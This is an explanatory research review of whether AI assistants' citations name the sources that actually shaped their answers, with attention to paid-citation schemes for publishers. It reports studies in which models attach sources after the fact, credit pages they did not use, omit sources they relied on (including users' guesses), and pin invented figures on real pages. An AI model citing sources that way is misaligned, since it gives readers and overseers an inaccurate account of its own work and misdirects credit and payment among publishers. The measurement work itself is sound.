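# Paid citations in AI assistants: do they name the sources that informed the answer?

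## How does an AI assistant come to cite a source?

Many answers from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity carry citations, which are links from a sentence to a web page. The answers are written by a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. A citation looks like a footnote in a scholarly article, which would mean that the author consulted the work and took something from it, but it may mean only that the page agrees with the sentence. The difference started to matter financially in 2025 and 2026, when several companies began to pay publishers whose pages their assistants cite or draw on.

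### One question, step by step

An assistant that searches the web before it answers fetches passages from a search index and adds them to the model's input for use in the answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and Google also calls it grounding.

Google's documentation for developers who build on Gemini illustrates the process with the question "Who won the euro 2024?" The model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. In this case it does search, using the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The model then uses the results to write two sentences: Spain beat England 2–1 in the final, and the win was Spain's record fourth European title. The response includes annotations that link characters 0 to 56 to a page on Al Jazeera's site and characters 57 to 124 to a page on UEFA's. The developer's app can use these annotations to show a clickable link beside each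 span.

In the data, a citation is a start position, an end position, a title and an address. None of these fields measures how much the page shaped the words. OpenAI describes its version of this record as marking the places in a response "where those sources were used", but two character positions cannot show that a source was used.

Assistants seldom search for the user's exact words. Google's guide for website owners describes query fan-out, in which the model runs several related searches at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website streams to the browser during an answer, including the search queries. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast setting, averaged 1.45 queries per answer and never searched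 for the question exactly as typed in 1,600 runs. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a setting that reasons at length first, averaged 11.8 queries over about three rounds of searching.

After a search, the model may receive the full text of a retrieved page or only a couple of lines. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a new Google document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. According to that article, for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with Google's search results, Google gives the model snippets from the ranked pages. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and search inside it, and developers can adjust how much text from the results reaches the model.

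The last step is choosing which supporting links to show and in what form. Schwartz reports that Google's systems do this by weighing ranking signals against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. Layout and diversity are sensible aims for a results page, but they are unrelated to which page the model used for its answer.

### From crawl to click

A publisher's page can go through five events along this route. Payment schemes attach to different ones, so the words need fixed meanings.

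- *Crawled*: an automated program visits the page and copies it. OpenAI runs one crawler for its search index and another for training data, and site owners can block either. Where a site allows both, a single visit may serve both purposes. A third program fetches pages live when a user's question calls for it.
- *Retrieved*: the search step returns the page for a particular question.
- *Read*: some of the page's text enters the model's input.
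- *Cited*: the answer carries a link to the page.
- *Clicked*: the user follows the link and arrives at the publisher's site.

AI assistants don't cite most of the pages they retrieve. In the runs that Jiang and colleagues recorded, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main candidate pages per answer and cited 6.5. GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved about three times as many (74) but cited only about one more (7.8), though on a smaller and different set of questions. These citation counts include pages that ChatGPT attached to a selected reference but didn't necessarily display separately, so a stricter count would be lower.

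Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found a steeper drop when they put 651 questions about American home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, through the company's programming interface. The model consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own search list and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages.

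In that study, the model's searches had returned all 22,315 of the addresses it cited. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined an earlier set of about 14,000 answers, from March and April 2025, and could not find 7% of the citations by OpenAI's GPT-4o models in the search logs. Either the company had trimmed the logs or the models had produced the addresses from memory, but the data did not show which. Ordinary users mostly see the inline citations, but OpenAI now also offers developers a separate, longer list of every address the model consulted. xAI, the maker of Grok, likewise distinguishes inline citations from sources encountered during the search.

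### What the model holds from training

Parametric memory is what a model knows from training rather than from retrieval. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, in ways that let it recall recurring facts from the training text without looking them up. A model can therefore answer some questions, such as what the capital of Germany is, without retrieving a page. The publishers whose articles supplied the fact during training contributed something to the answer, but the parameters don't contain a list of those articles' addresses to link to.

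Assistants sometimes answer without searching, even when search is available. OpenAI tells developers that the model can choose whether to search based on the prompt. In the 2025 sample, Strauss and colleagues found that 15.6% of answers from models in search mode had no logged site visit. The share was 24% for GPT-4o and 34% for Gemini. Those models are now old, and incomplete logs may have inflated the figures.

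An AI assistant can search the web and still answer without citing a source. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers in the 2025 sample, although its logs recorded site visits for about two thirds of them, so many of the uncited answers must have followed a search. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search services, takes its small share of uncited responses as a sign that the models occasionally rely on internal knowledge, but a missing citation is weak evidence of that on its own.

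A single answer can also draw on both memory and retrieval. Chen and Koudas looked at cases where ChatGPT's model named a brand that the question had not mentioned, and in 46% of them no cited page named the brand. Some of those names could have come from pages that the model read but did not cite, since it cites only about 3 of every 26 pages it reads. But when support from cited pages was equal, the odds that the model named a brand were 5.8 times as high if it also recommended that brand with search turned off, which suggests that a good part of the 46% came from memory. Memory also affects what the model searches for. The model included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases when it already associated the brand with the question, compared with 11% otherwise, so some pages may be retrieved because the model already had the brand's name in memory.

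### Three ways to produce a citation

Researchers have used three main methods to build systems that cite sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) ranks them by how likely each is to misreport what the model did.

The simplest method is to have the model write an answer from memory, then run a separate search for pages that agree with it. *MedCite* (2025) uses this method in one of its medical experiments, taking the citations from a search of the medical literature. Because the search happens after the model has written the sentence, it cannot have influenced what the sentence says. At best, the search happens to find a page that was also in the training data and taught the model the fact.

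A system can instead retrieve pages, write the answer with those pages in the input, and attach sources in a separate later step. That step looks for a page that matches the finished sentence, and it has no access to which pages the model drew on, if any. If five retrieved pages all give the score of a football final, it picks the one that best fits the wording, and it is a coincidence if the model drew on that page. In the version that Wallat and colleagues describe, the later step runs a fresh search and may not return the original pages at all.

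Some systems, however, attach sources afterwards by using the model's hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes) or its attention patterns (how strongly each word it writes draws on each part of the input), as *C²-Cite* (2026) notes in its review of methods. This kind of tracing at least examines the process that produced the sentence. It takes extra computation, and outsiders cannot do it on a commercial model whose internals the company keeps closed.

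The remaining way is to retrieve pages and have the model write its citations along with the answer. Developers get this behaviour by prompting the model or training it further. The pages are in the model's context while it writes both the sentence and the citation marker, so the marker can reflect what the model is drawing on, but it doesn't have to. The model generates the marker as it generates any other text, by producing what fits. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. The model can produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite the first document, and the output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. It can also cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there.

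An experiment by Chen and Koudas suggests that whether a model cites a source can depend on the source's position as well as its content. They showed ChatGPT's model eight real sources for each of 100 questions and varied only the order. The same source was cited in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Position may also have affected how much the model used the source, so the result does not prove that the citations misreported which sources informed the answer. Gemini's model showed no such effect.

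Most research systems fetch pages before writing. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found that 58% of the approaches using external sources retrieve first, while 18% write first and look for evidence later. It is harder to establish what commercial products do. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that companies often decide out of public view how to select sources, write answers and display citations. Google's wording suggests a mix of the two approaches. According to Schwartz, the model writes the response from the results it found and "then" links to pages that support it, a step Google calls corroboration. An earlier Google page, *AI features and your website*, refers to models that identify more supporting pages while the response is still being written. Both descriptions are about pages that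 support the answer, and a page can do that without having informed it.

### Correctness, precision and recall

Researchers have mostly measured citation correctness, which means that the cited source supports the sentence it is attached to. They often automate the test with a natural language inference model, a program that predicts whether one text implies another. A correct citation can still accompany a false claim if the source is wrong too.

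Two numbers summarise a whole answer. Citation precision is the share of its citations that are correct. Citation recall is the share of its statements that have a correct citation. Take an invented answer of three sentences:

1. Spain won Euro 2024. (Cites a match report and UEFA's tournament page; both support it.)
2. Spain beat England 2–1 in the final. (Cites a preview published the day before the match, which cannot support the score.)
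3. It was Spain's fourth European title. (No citation.)

Two of the answer's three citations are correct, so precision is two thirds. Only the first of its three sentences has a correct citation, so recall is one third. Deleting the link to the preview would raise precision to 100% without changing recall, which is why researchers report both.

Neither number depends on where the sentences came from. The scores are the same whether the model read the match report closely or had the result from training and picked the report because it matched. A stricter standard, citation faithfulness, distinguishes these cases by requiring that the cited source both support the sentence and have causally influenced it.

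That distinction matters more when publishers are paid for citations. Publishers have long earned advertising income from readers sent by search engines, but an assistant that answers the question directly gives readers less reason to visit. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Seer Interactive that, as of September 2025, click-through rates to ordinary search results were 62% lower when an AI Overview was present, though the questions that trigger an Overview may differ from the rest. Some companies now promise to compensate publishers, but Patel and colleagues describe the rules as opaque and see no clear evidence that payments depend on a source's relevance to the answer. A misplaced citation misleads the reader and deprives the overlooked publisher of some credit and a few visits. If citations are paid, it can also send income to a publisher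 whose page merely agreed with the answer, and both the publishers and the company paying them have a financial interest in which sources are cited.

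## What makes a citation faithful to what informed the answer?

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for a faithful citation. The system must have retrieved the cited page for the question, and the page must support the claim and have causally influenced it.

The "claim" is the full proposition behind the cited words. For example, an assistant may attach a citation to the word "tallest" when the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The 2024 draft by Wallat and colleagues applied the conditions to the cited words alone, so a page that contained the word "tallest" but nothing about penguins could satisfy them.

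Requiring that the system retrieved the cited page rules out invented addresses and sources the model saw only in training. When a claim comes from parametric memory, Wallat and colleagues want the assistant to omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. So if a model learned a fact from a newspaper's archive during training, it can faithfully cite the newspaper for that fact only if the search also returns the article and the model uses it.

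### The Berlin example

The model with one page on Germany's capital and another on Berlin's nightlife can attach three kinds of citation to its answer:

- *Faithful*: it took the answer from the capital page and cites that page.
- *Post-rationalised but correct*: it answered from memory and cites the capital page because that page agrees.
- *Post-rationalised and wrong*: it answered from memory and cites the nightlife page.

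A reader who opens the link can catch only the nightlife citation.

Post-rationalisation means producing a statement first and then attaching a source that appears to fit. Citations can also be unfaithful when the model isn't relying on memory. For example, it might take a fact from one retrieved page but cite another that repeats it, which credits the wrong publisher.

A page can also influence a claim without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues count a citation to such a page as unfaithful. For instance, a page saying only that Bonn is no longer the capital might help lead the model to answer "Berlin", but citing it would be unfaithful because the page doesn't name Berlin.

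A faithful citation, like a merely correct one, can accompany a false answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, giving the date as 8 August 2026. The model ran one search, opened no page, confirmed the claim and cited an outdated article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. If the model relied on the search snippet from that article, the citation was faithful and the answer was wrong. (Walters and colleagues use "unfaithful" differently, for a citation whose page contradicts the answer. In the terms used here, that citation is incorrect.)

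### Two conditions that a faithful citation must meet

Because an answer doesn't show which sources influenced it, Wallat and colleagues propose two concrete conditions. Both are necessary, but meeting them does not prove that a citation is faithful.

One condition is that if someone changes the relevant information on the cited page, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement another way, such as from another page or its own memory. Suppose the page now gives Munich as the capital and the model still answers "Berlin". It may never have used the page, or it may have relied on the page before the change and on memory afterward. Wallat and colleagues did not test this condition because distinguishing these cases would require a better view of the model's internal workings.

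Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid part of the problem by changing a value, usually a date, in every retrieved passage that contains it, so that only the model's memory holds the original. A model that reports the new value must have taken it from the passages, and one that repeats the original is answering from memory. However, this tests a model only when its memory and the passages conflict, and in ordinary use they mostly agree. A model that normally relies on a page might also reject an implausible value. Abbas and colleagues found more answers from memory when the false dates were further from the true ones.

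The other condition is that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show a model failing this condition in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They asked a small open model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that was also in the model's input. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

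Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model might just be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the cartoon passage does contain the words after the edit. That seems unlikely here because the fragment breaks off before it says whom Ledger plays, but it could explain other cases.

A model could also pass this test without being faithful, by always answering from memory, citing whichever page matches best, and never being distracted by an irrelevant one. This is one reason van Dort and Heuss (2026), the latter also a co-author of the definition, argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a citation is faithful. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on simple questions, once with a page containing the answer and once with an irrelevant page, and swapped its intermediate computations between the two runs. Its decision to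 cite depended heavily on whether the page and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda, and less on its internal representation of the answer. So the decision to cite can run alongside the answering instead of following from it, at least in one small model on single-fact questions.

Another test, in *ProvenAI* (2026), counts a source as influential if removing it changes the answer or the citations. Taken literally, this test is too broad for deciding payments, because removing a page that the model cited but did not use also changes the citations.

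### The model already knew the fact

A citation can be faithful even if the model could have answered without the source. For example, a model that can name the capital of Germany unaided may still take the answer from the page it is given. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims for which a small model could supply the value without any passages. When they put false values in the passages, the model gave the false value for 191 of those claims.

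Faithfulness is harder to judge in the usual case, where the page and the model's memory agree and either alone would have been enough to produce the claim. The definition requires causal influence but doesn't specify whether a page influences a claim that the model would have made without it.

Replacing the link with "model memory" would be honest but would leave readers no page to check. It might be better to keep the link and explain that the claim came from memory and the linked page agrees with it. That page would earn the full fee under a rule that pays per citation, but little or nothing under one that pays for contribution, if anyone could measure the contribution. Neither rule would pay the publishers whose articles the model learned the fact from.

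### Two outlets carry the same agency story

Suppose two newspapers publish the same Reuters report on an earthquake, and the model retrieves both copies and bases its answer on that story. Removing either copy would not change the answer, because the other remains. If a page influences an answer only when the answer would have been different without it, then neither copy had any influence, which is absurd. If a page influences an answer when the model draws on its text, both copies may qualify, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

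When two newspapers carry the same Reuters story, a reader would want Reuters named, with a link to whichever copy opens without a subscription. A per-citation rule pays the newspaper that gets the link. A rule that pays for each copy according to how much worse the answer would be without it pays neither newspaper, because the other copy supplies the same information, though other rules could split the credit. Reuters earns something only if a contract provides for it.

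Which of two equivalent pages a model cites can depend on formatting rather than reporting. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took 113 pairs of pages that GPT-5.4 had retrieved in the same search and that had passed a screen for supporting the same fact. They excluded syndicated copies, so this is only a near match for the agency story. They rewrote one page in each pair both as continuous prose and with headings and lists, then had the model answer again with the rest of its input fixed. The page received about half a citation more per answer when it had headings and lists, but the total number of citations per answer did not increase. Selvam and Ghosh point out that a citation to either page would be correct, so choosing between them is a matter of allocating credit.

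### A page shaped the answer but no single sentence

An answer about choosing a mortgage might follow the order of a magazine's four-step guide while taking every fact from other sources. The guide influenced the answer, but no citation to it can be faithful because there is no claim for it to support.

Most readers would want the magazine credited if its scheme was original, as scholars do when they write "following" and a name, but wouldn't miss the credit if the steps were obvious. Under a per-citation rule, the magazine earns nothing. It could earn something under a rule based on judged contribution, but only if the judge compares whole answers rather than judging sentence by sentence.

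This case shows a wider gap in the definition, which covers only the citations an answer includes. An assistant could rely on five pages, cite only one of them, and still have no unfaithful citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial share of claims in assistants' answers were supported only by search results that the assistants did not cite. Some of these matches may be coincidences, so they don't prove that the uncited results influenced the answers, but a publisher worried about under-citing would have reason to examine those results.

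### The model read a page and rejected it

Suppose a model opens a page with an old population figure, then reports a newer figure from another page. The old page can't be a faithful citation for the newer figure, which it doesn't support. It could be a faithful citation for a different sentence, such as "An earlier estimate was lower."

Readers would want that sentence if experts still disagree, but probably not if the page is merely out of date. Scientists often cite work to contrast it with something else. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of its citations even with live web search, compared with 33% for human authors. The human figure is high because the researchers chose a sample with equal numbers of supporting, contrasting and neutral citations, but the model still fell far short of it.

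The rejected page may have improved the answer by prompting the model to check further. A payment for each page read would cover it, but a payment per citation would cover it only if the answer mentioned the disagreement.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model rejected a page. Walters and colleagues gave small open models a prompt that stated a footballer's old club and included his current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. When one of them, qwen3-8b, wrongly gave the old club, the new club had typically ranked above it for part of the computation and fallen behind only in the final layers. The page had affected the model's processing but had not determined the claim.

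In about a quarter of the records, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested gave both the false date from the passages and the date it had memorized, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues count this as using the passage, but human judges often did not. The judges' majority verdict differed from the automatic label on 20 of 116 items, and 15 of those were answers that followed the passage while flagging it as wrong.

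### An article repeats another outlet's reporting

Suppose a local newspaper spends months on an investigation, a national site summarises it, and the assistant retrieves only the summary. A citation to the summary can meet all three conditions, but a citation to the investigation can't be faithful because the assistant never retrieved it, even though the answer would not exist without it.

The reader's interest and the definition differ most clearly here. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) note that primary sources tend to be more useful than derivative ones as citations in written reports. They use a separate relevance score to rank the sources that qualify. Such a score can help the local newspaper only if its article is among those sources.

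A per-citation rule would pay the national site. So would a rule based on measured contribution, however accurate the measurements, if it compared only the retrieved pages. Paying the newspaper would require tracing the story back to it, which is easy if the summary names its source and difficult otherwise.

### Is support enough?

One objection is that readers don't need to know whether a cited source informed the answer. Someone who asks for the diameter of the moon needs a reliable page that gives 3,475 kilometres, whether or not the model got the number there. Worledge and colleagues call this kind of sourcing corroborative and consider it sufficient for question answering and fact-checking.

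Abbas and colleagues disagree, because they think a page that merely agrees with a claim cannot confirm it. For plain facts that seems too strong. If the model answered from memory and the page's author worked independently, the page is, if anything, further evidence for the claim. Selection is a real problem, though, since a model looking for a page that agrees may pass over those that don't. Wallat and colleagues also point to law and medicine, where the documents are complex and simple fact-checking may not be enough. Readers there may have to rely on the answer having come from the cited document, so how the answer was produced matters to them.

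Support is a much weaker basis for dividing money. Worledge and colleagues observe that the set of pages supporting a sentence doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so the set can't show what a particular model used. Completeness also matters more for payment. A reader checking a fact needs only one or two good pages, even if fifty others agree, but a contributor left out of a payment loses income.

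Worledge and colleagues call for contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that shaped the output, when the goal is to compensate authors. It should find all the important contributors and give consistent results when someone repeats the question. They define it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. The same requirements apply to retrieved pages, although removing a page from the input is far easier than retraining a model. Citations don't meet the consistency requirement. When Selvam and Ghosh generated answers again from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

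A company could reasonably say that it is paying for a page that lets readers verify the answer, even if the model could have produced the answer without it. But dozens of pages may offer the same check, and the money goes to whichever one the assistant happened to link.

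## How often do citations misreport what the model used?

An assistant can misreport its sources by citing a page that did not inform the sentence, or by using a page without citing it. Researchers look for wrongly cited pages by altering what a model reads and checking whether its citations change. They estimate missing citations mostly by comparing search logs with the links in the answers.

### The planting probe

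If a model cites a passage because of what the passage says, a few stray words at the end of some other passage shouldn't attract the citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia pages can answer. Their test, the planting probe, has four steps:

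1. The model receives a question and five short Wikipedia passages, and writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four words such as "Emperor penguin", and paste it at the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the phrase now carries a citation to the altered passage.

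When the researchers pasted the phrase into a randomly chosen passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else.

These percentages cover only the 63–70% of reruns in which the model produced the same phrase again. Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but that figure is the share of planted phrases that drew a citation in the type of passage most likely to be cited, not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that name the wrong source.

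Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so the altered passage could gain a citation while the original passage keeps its own. The added citation would then be superfluous rather than misplaced.

### A repeat with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used about 500 questions from each of four collections and again supplied five passages per question. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could switch a sentence's citation to the altered passage only by dropping its citation of another passage.

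The researchers copied the four consecutive words of the sentence that had the most characters in total. In their main test, they planted these words in a passage that the search had returned but the model had not cited for that sentence. They also tried replacing an uncited passage with one from a different question and planting the words there. After the rerun, a program found the sentence that best matched the original and checked which passage that sentence cited.

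| Question set | Source of the passages | Citation moved to an uncited passage | Citation moved to a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

The answer about Heath Ledger, whose citation moved to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, comes from the Natural Questions set.

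With the same model and prompt, the rate was much lower for web pages than for Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether the style of the passages or the longer answers caused the difference. Either way, a single rate doesn't describe a model's behaviour in general. The rates exclude the 17–37% of questions the model declined to answer, as well as answers that broke the citation format.

Their main addition to the method is a control that measures how often the model cites the passage when nothing has been planted in it. Without that figure, nobody can tell how many of the citations the planting caused.

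For a passage that the model had not cited for the sentence, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four planted words restores the original input, and because the model always chose its most likely next word, it would write the same answer, with no citation to that passage for that sentence. For passages from another question, both the passage and the planted words change, so Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate. Across the four models in their study, the models cited the passage without the planted words in 17 of 7,625 reruns, or 0.2%. The last column of the table already subtracts this rate.

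The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If any citation to such a passage in the new answer counts, the rate without planted words is 100%, because the researchers chose the passages for being cited. With planted words, the rate is 79% to 90%. Planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, so the high planted rates alone are not evidence of unfaithfulness.

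A stricter count of only the sentence that supplied the words does show an effect. The citation moved in 11–20% of cases, although only the web-page set had enough questions for a reliable estimate (67 of 623).

Wallat and colleagues describe a check on the copied phrase itself, so the 100% baseline doesn't apply directly to their 55%. But they ran no comparison without planting, so it is unclear how much of the 55% the planting caused. The drop from 57% to 14% on Natural Questions doesn't mean that models have improved, because the two studies used different models, rules for choosing the words and scoring, and only Khan and Bhuyan limited each sentence to one citation.

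### What does a moved citation mean?

Khan and Bhuyan estimate that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful for Wikipedia-based questions. The total across the three Wikipedia sets is 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. Whether "unfaithful" is the right word for all 145 is harder to settle.

The rival reading is that the model is only obeying its prompt to answer from the passages. How well this fits depends on which four words the rule picked. If the sentence were "Canberra is Australia's capital", the four words would state the whole fact, and the altered passage would support the sentence as well as any other page does. The fragment "Heath Ledger plays the" does not state a whole fact. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how many of the moved citations involve a whole fact and how many involve only a fragment.

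They also always placed the words at the end of the passage. If the model tends to cite text in that position, the measured rate partly reflects that tendency.

A moved citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model could have read the name in the passage about Ledger and then attached the citation by matching words.

A citation that does not move may still be unfaithful if the answer came from memory. The share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than 14%. That figure measures how easily four words can move a citation away from a passage that supports the sentence. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning moved their citations at broadly similar rates.

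In 37% of the questions from Natural Questions, all five passages came from a single document, so a citation that moved from one passage to another would still have pointed to the same article and would not have changed who gets paid. The other three collections had no such questions.

### Removing the information instead

A more direct test of influence is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* gives one example, in which a small model (3 billion parameters) received ten passages and was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One source the model cited had only a weak influence by this test, while removing any one of seven uncited sources changed the output.

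That example illustrates the problem but gives little evidence of how common it is. The system allowed only two citations per answer, so most of the ten passages had to go uncited. Its influence score counts changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same. The threshold for calling a passage influential is near the median score, so about half of the passages count as influential by design. The removal test needs about eleven runs per question, and the researchers switched it off for their full set of 7,405 questions.

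The largest removal test on current commercial models used a different kind of source, the user's own guess. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a question along with a guess worded as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The models had to end with a line naming any information their answer depended on, whether it came from the user or from documents.

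Each model also answered the same question four times without the guess. The researchers counted the guess as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the guess was present and in at most one of the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of the four runs without the guess, or if it did not adopt the guess when it was present.

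Nine of the eleven models credited the guess in only 1–31% of the cases where it had been influential. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did better, at 55%, but it also credited the guess in 23% of the cases where it had not been influential. GPT-5 mini credited the guess at similar rates whether it had been influential (71%) or not (65%), so a user could learn little from its credits about what it had relied on.

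These omissions come from a small share of the answers, because the models rarely followed a guess they would not have made themselves. Each model did so in between 126 and 396 of about 3,400 answers.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to how models cite web pages. A model may not treat a hesitant user as a source worth naming, and the kind of source clearly mattered in this study. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited the user's guess in 8% of the cases where the guess influenced its answer. When the researchers instead put an answer key in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), it credited the key in 92% of the cases where the key was influential.

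Zhou and colleagues tested passages only on small open models, which over-cited them, whereas the large models mostly under-cited the users' guesses. They gave one of the small models, Qwen3-8B, science questions along with passages that argued for a wrong answer. Before any extra training, the model credited the passage in 98% of the cases where the passage had influenced its answer, but also in 65% of the cases where it had not.

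The 65% also depends on how the test defines influence. The test counts a passage as non-influential if the model would have given the same answer without it, even if the model read and used the passage. The definition of faithfulness leaves open whether citing such a passage is faithful.

### Pages read but never cited

Strauss and colleagues used search logs to study how often commercial assistants leave out pages they found on their own, which experiments with five supplied passages can't show. The logs came from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question. The sample covers 13,929 answers given in March and April 2025 by 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

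Each answer's attribution gap is the number of different pages in the model's search log minus the number of those pages that the answer cited. The calculation excludes citations with no source behind them and citations to pages not in the log.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sample | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
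| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 1,309 (25%) | 2,198 (92%) | 663 (11%) |
| Answers with no logged page | 1,242 (24%) | 817 (34%) | 120 (2%) |

GPT-4o appears to cite nearly every page it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to little more than the pages the answer cited. That would make the gap between pages read and pages cited close to zero, whatever the model had read. The 2026 recordings by Jiang and colleagues fit that suspicion, since GPT-5.5 Instant cited fewer than a third of the candidate pages it retrieved. They cover a different model and were made in a different way, but they suggest that OpenAI's assistant doesn't cite every page it finds.

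Gemini's 92% may also partly reflect how the study counted citations. Strauss and colleagues looked for references in the text of the answer, whereas Gemini supplies its links as separate annotations. A developer who ignored those annotations would show the user no citations even if Google had supplied some. Perplexity had the most pages in its logs and also cited the most, so despite its large gap it gave publishers more credit than the other two did.

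Two models answered each question, so the study could also compare how much credit they gave on the same questions. Each additional page in the log brought 0.19 to 0.45 more citations, depending on the model. Versions of Perplexity's Sonar alone covered almost that whole range, and models differed more within companies than between them. So the amount of credit depends a good deal on how a company sets up its search and citation steps, and a company could presumably increase it without building a new model.

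Strauss and colleagues call the gap "ecosystem exploitation", a term that assumes the model used the logged pages. They treat every logged page as relevant because they believe the companies had already filtered out the rest. But a relevant page may not have informed the answer. A model might find ten pages that repeat the same announcement, take the facts from two of them and cite those two. The gap would be eight, even though none of the eight uncited pages contributed to the answer. A filtered log may also omit pages that did contribute. The gap is best read as a count of pages that the assistant considered but did not cite, with an unknown number missing.

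### Research agents in 2026

Research agents search repeatedly and then write a long report with citations. The 2026 studies of these agents mostly measure whether the cited page supports the sentence that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents, fetched each cited page, and had another model judge whether the page supported the facts in the sentence.

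For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The pages supported the facts much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported facts from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

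The strict scoring probably lowers these figures. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also counts uncertain cases as failures.

Every citation that fails this check is also unfaithful, because faithfulness requires the page to support the sentence. But it may still credit the right publisher. An agent that takes a figure from a newspaper's article and misstates it has still named the newspaper it used. An agent that answers from memory and then cites a page that supports the answer will pass the check, even though the page didn't inform the answer. The 39–77% therefore can't be used to estimate how often payments would go to the wrong publisher.

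*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces sentences back through three open-source systems to get closer to the source of the errors. In these systems, one component searches and summarises pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citations can drop out each time one component passes text to the next.

Citation recall, the share of statements with a correct citation, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers sorted the failures into four kinds: a component invented the claim, relied on uncited input, left its own sentence uncited, or cited only some of the sources it needed. The orchestrator introduced 85% of AI-Q's errors, and most of these were citation errors rather than invented claims. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the web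 pages behind them. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, mostly failed by attaching an invented statistic to a real source.

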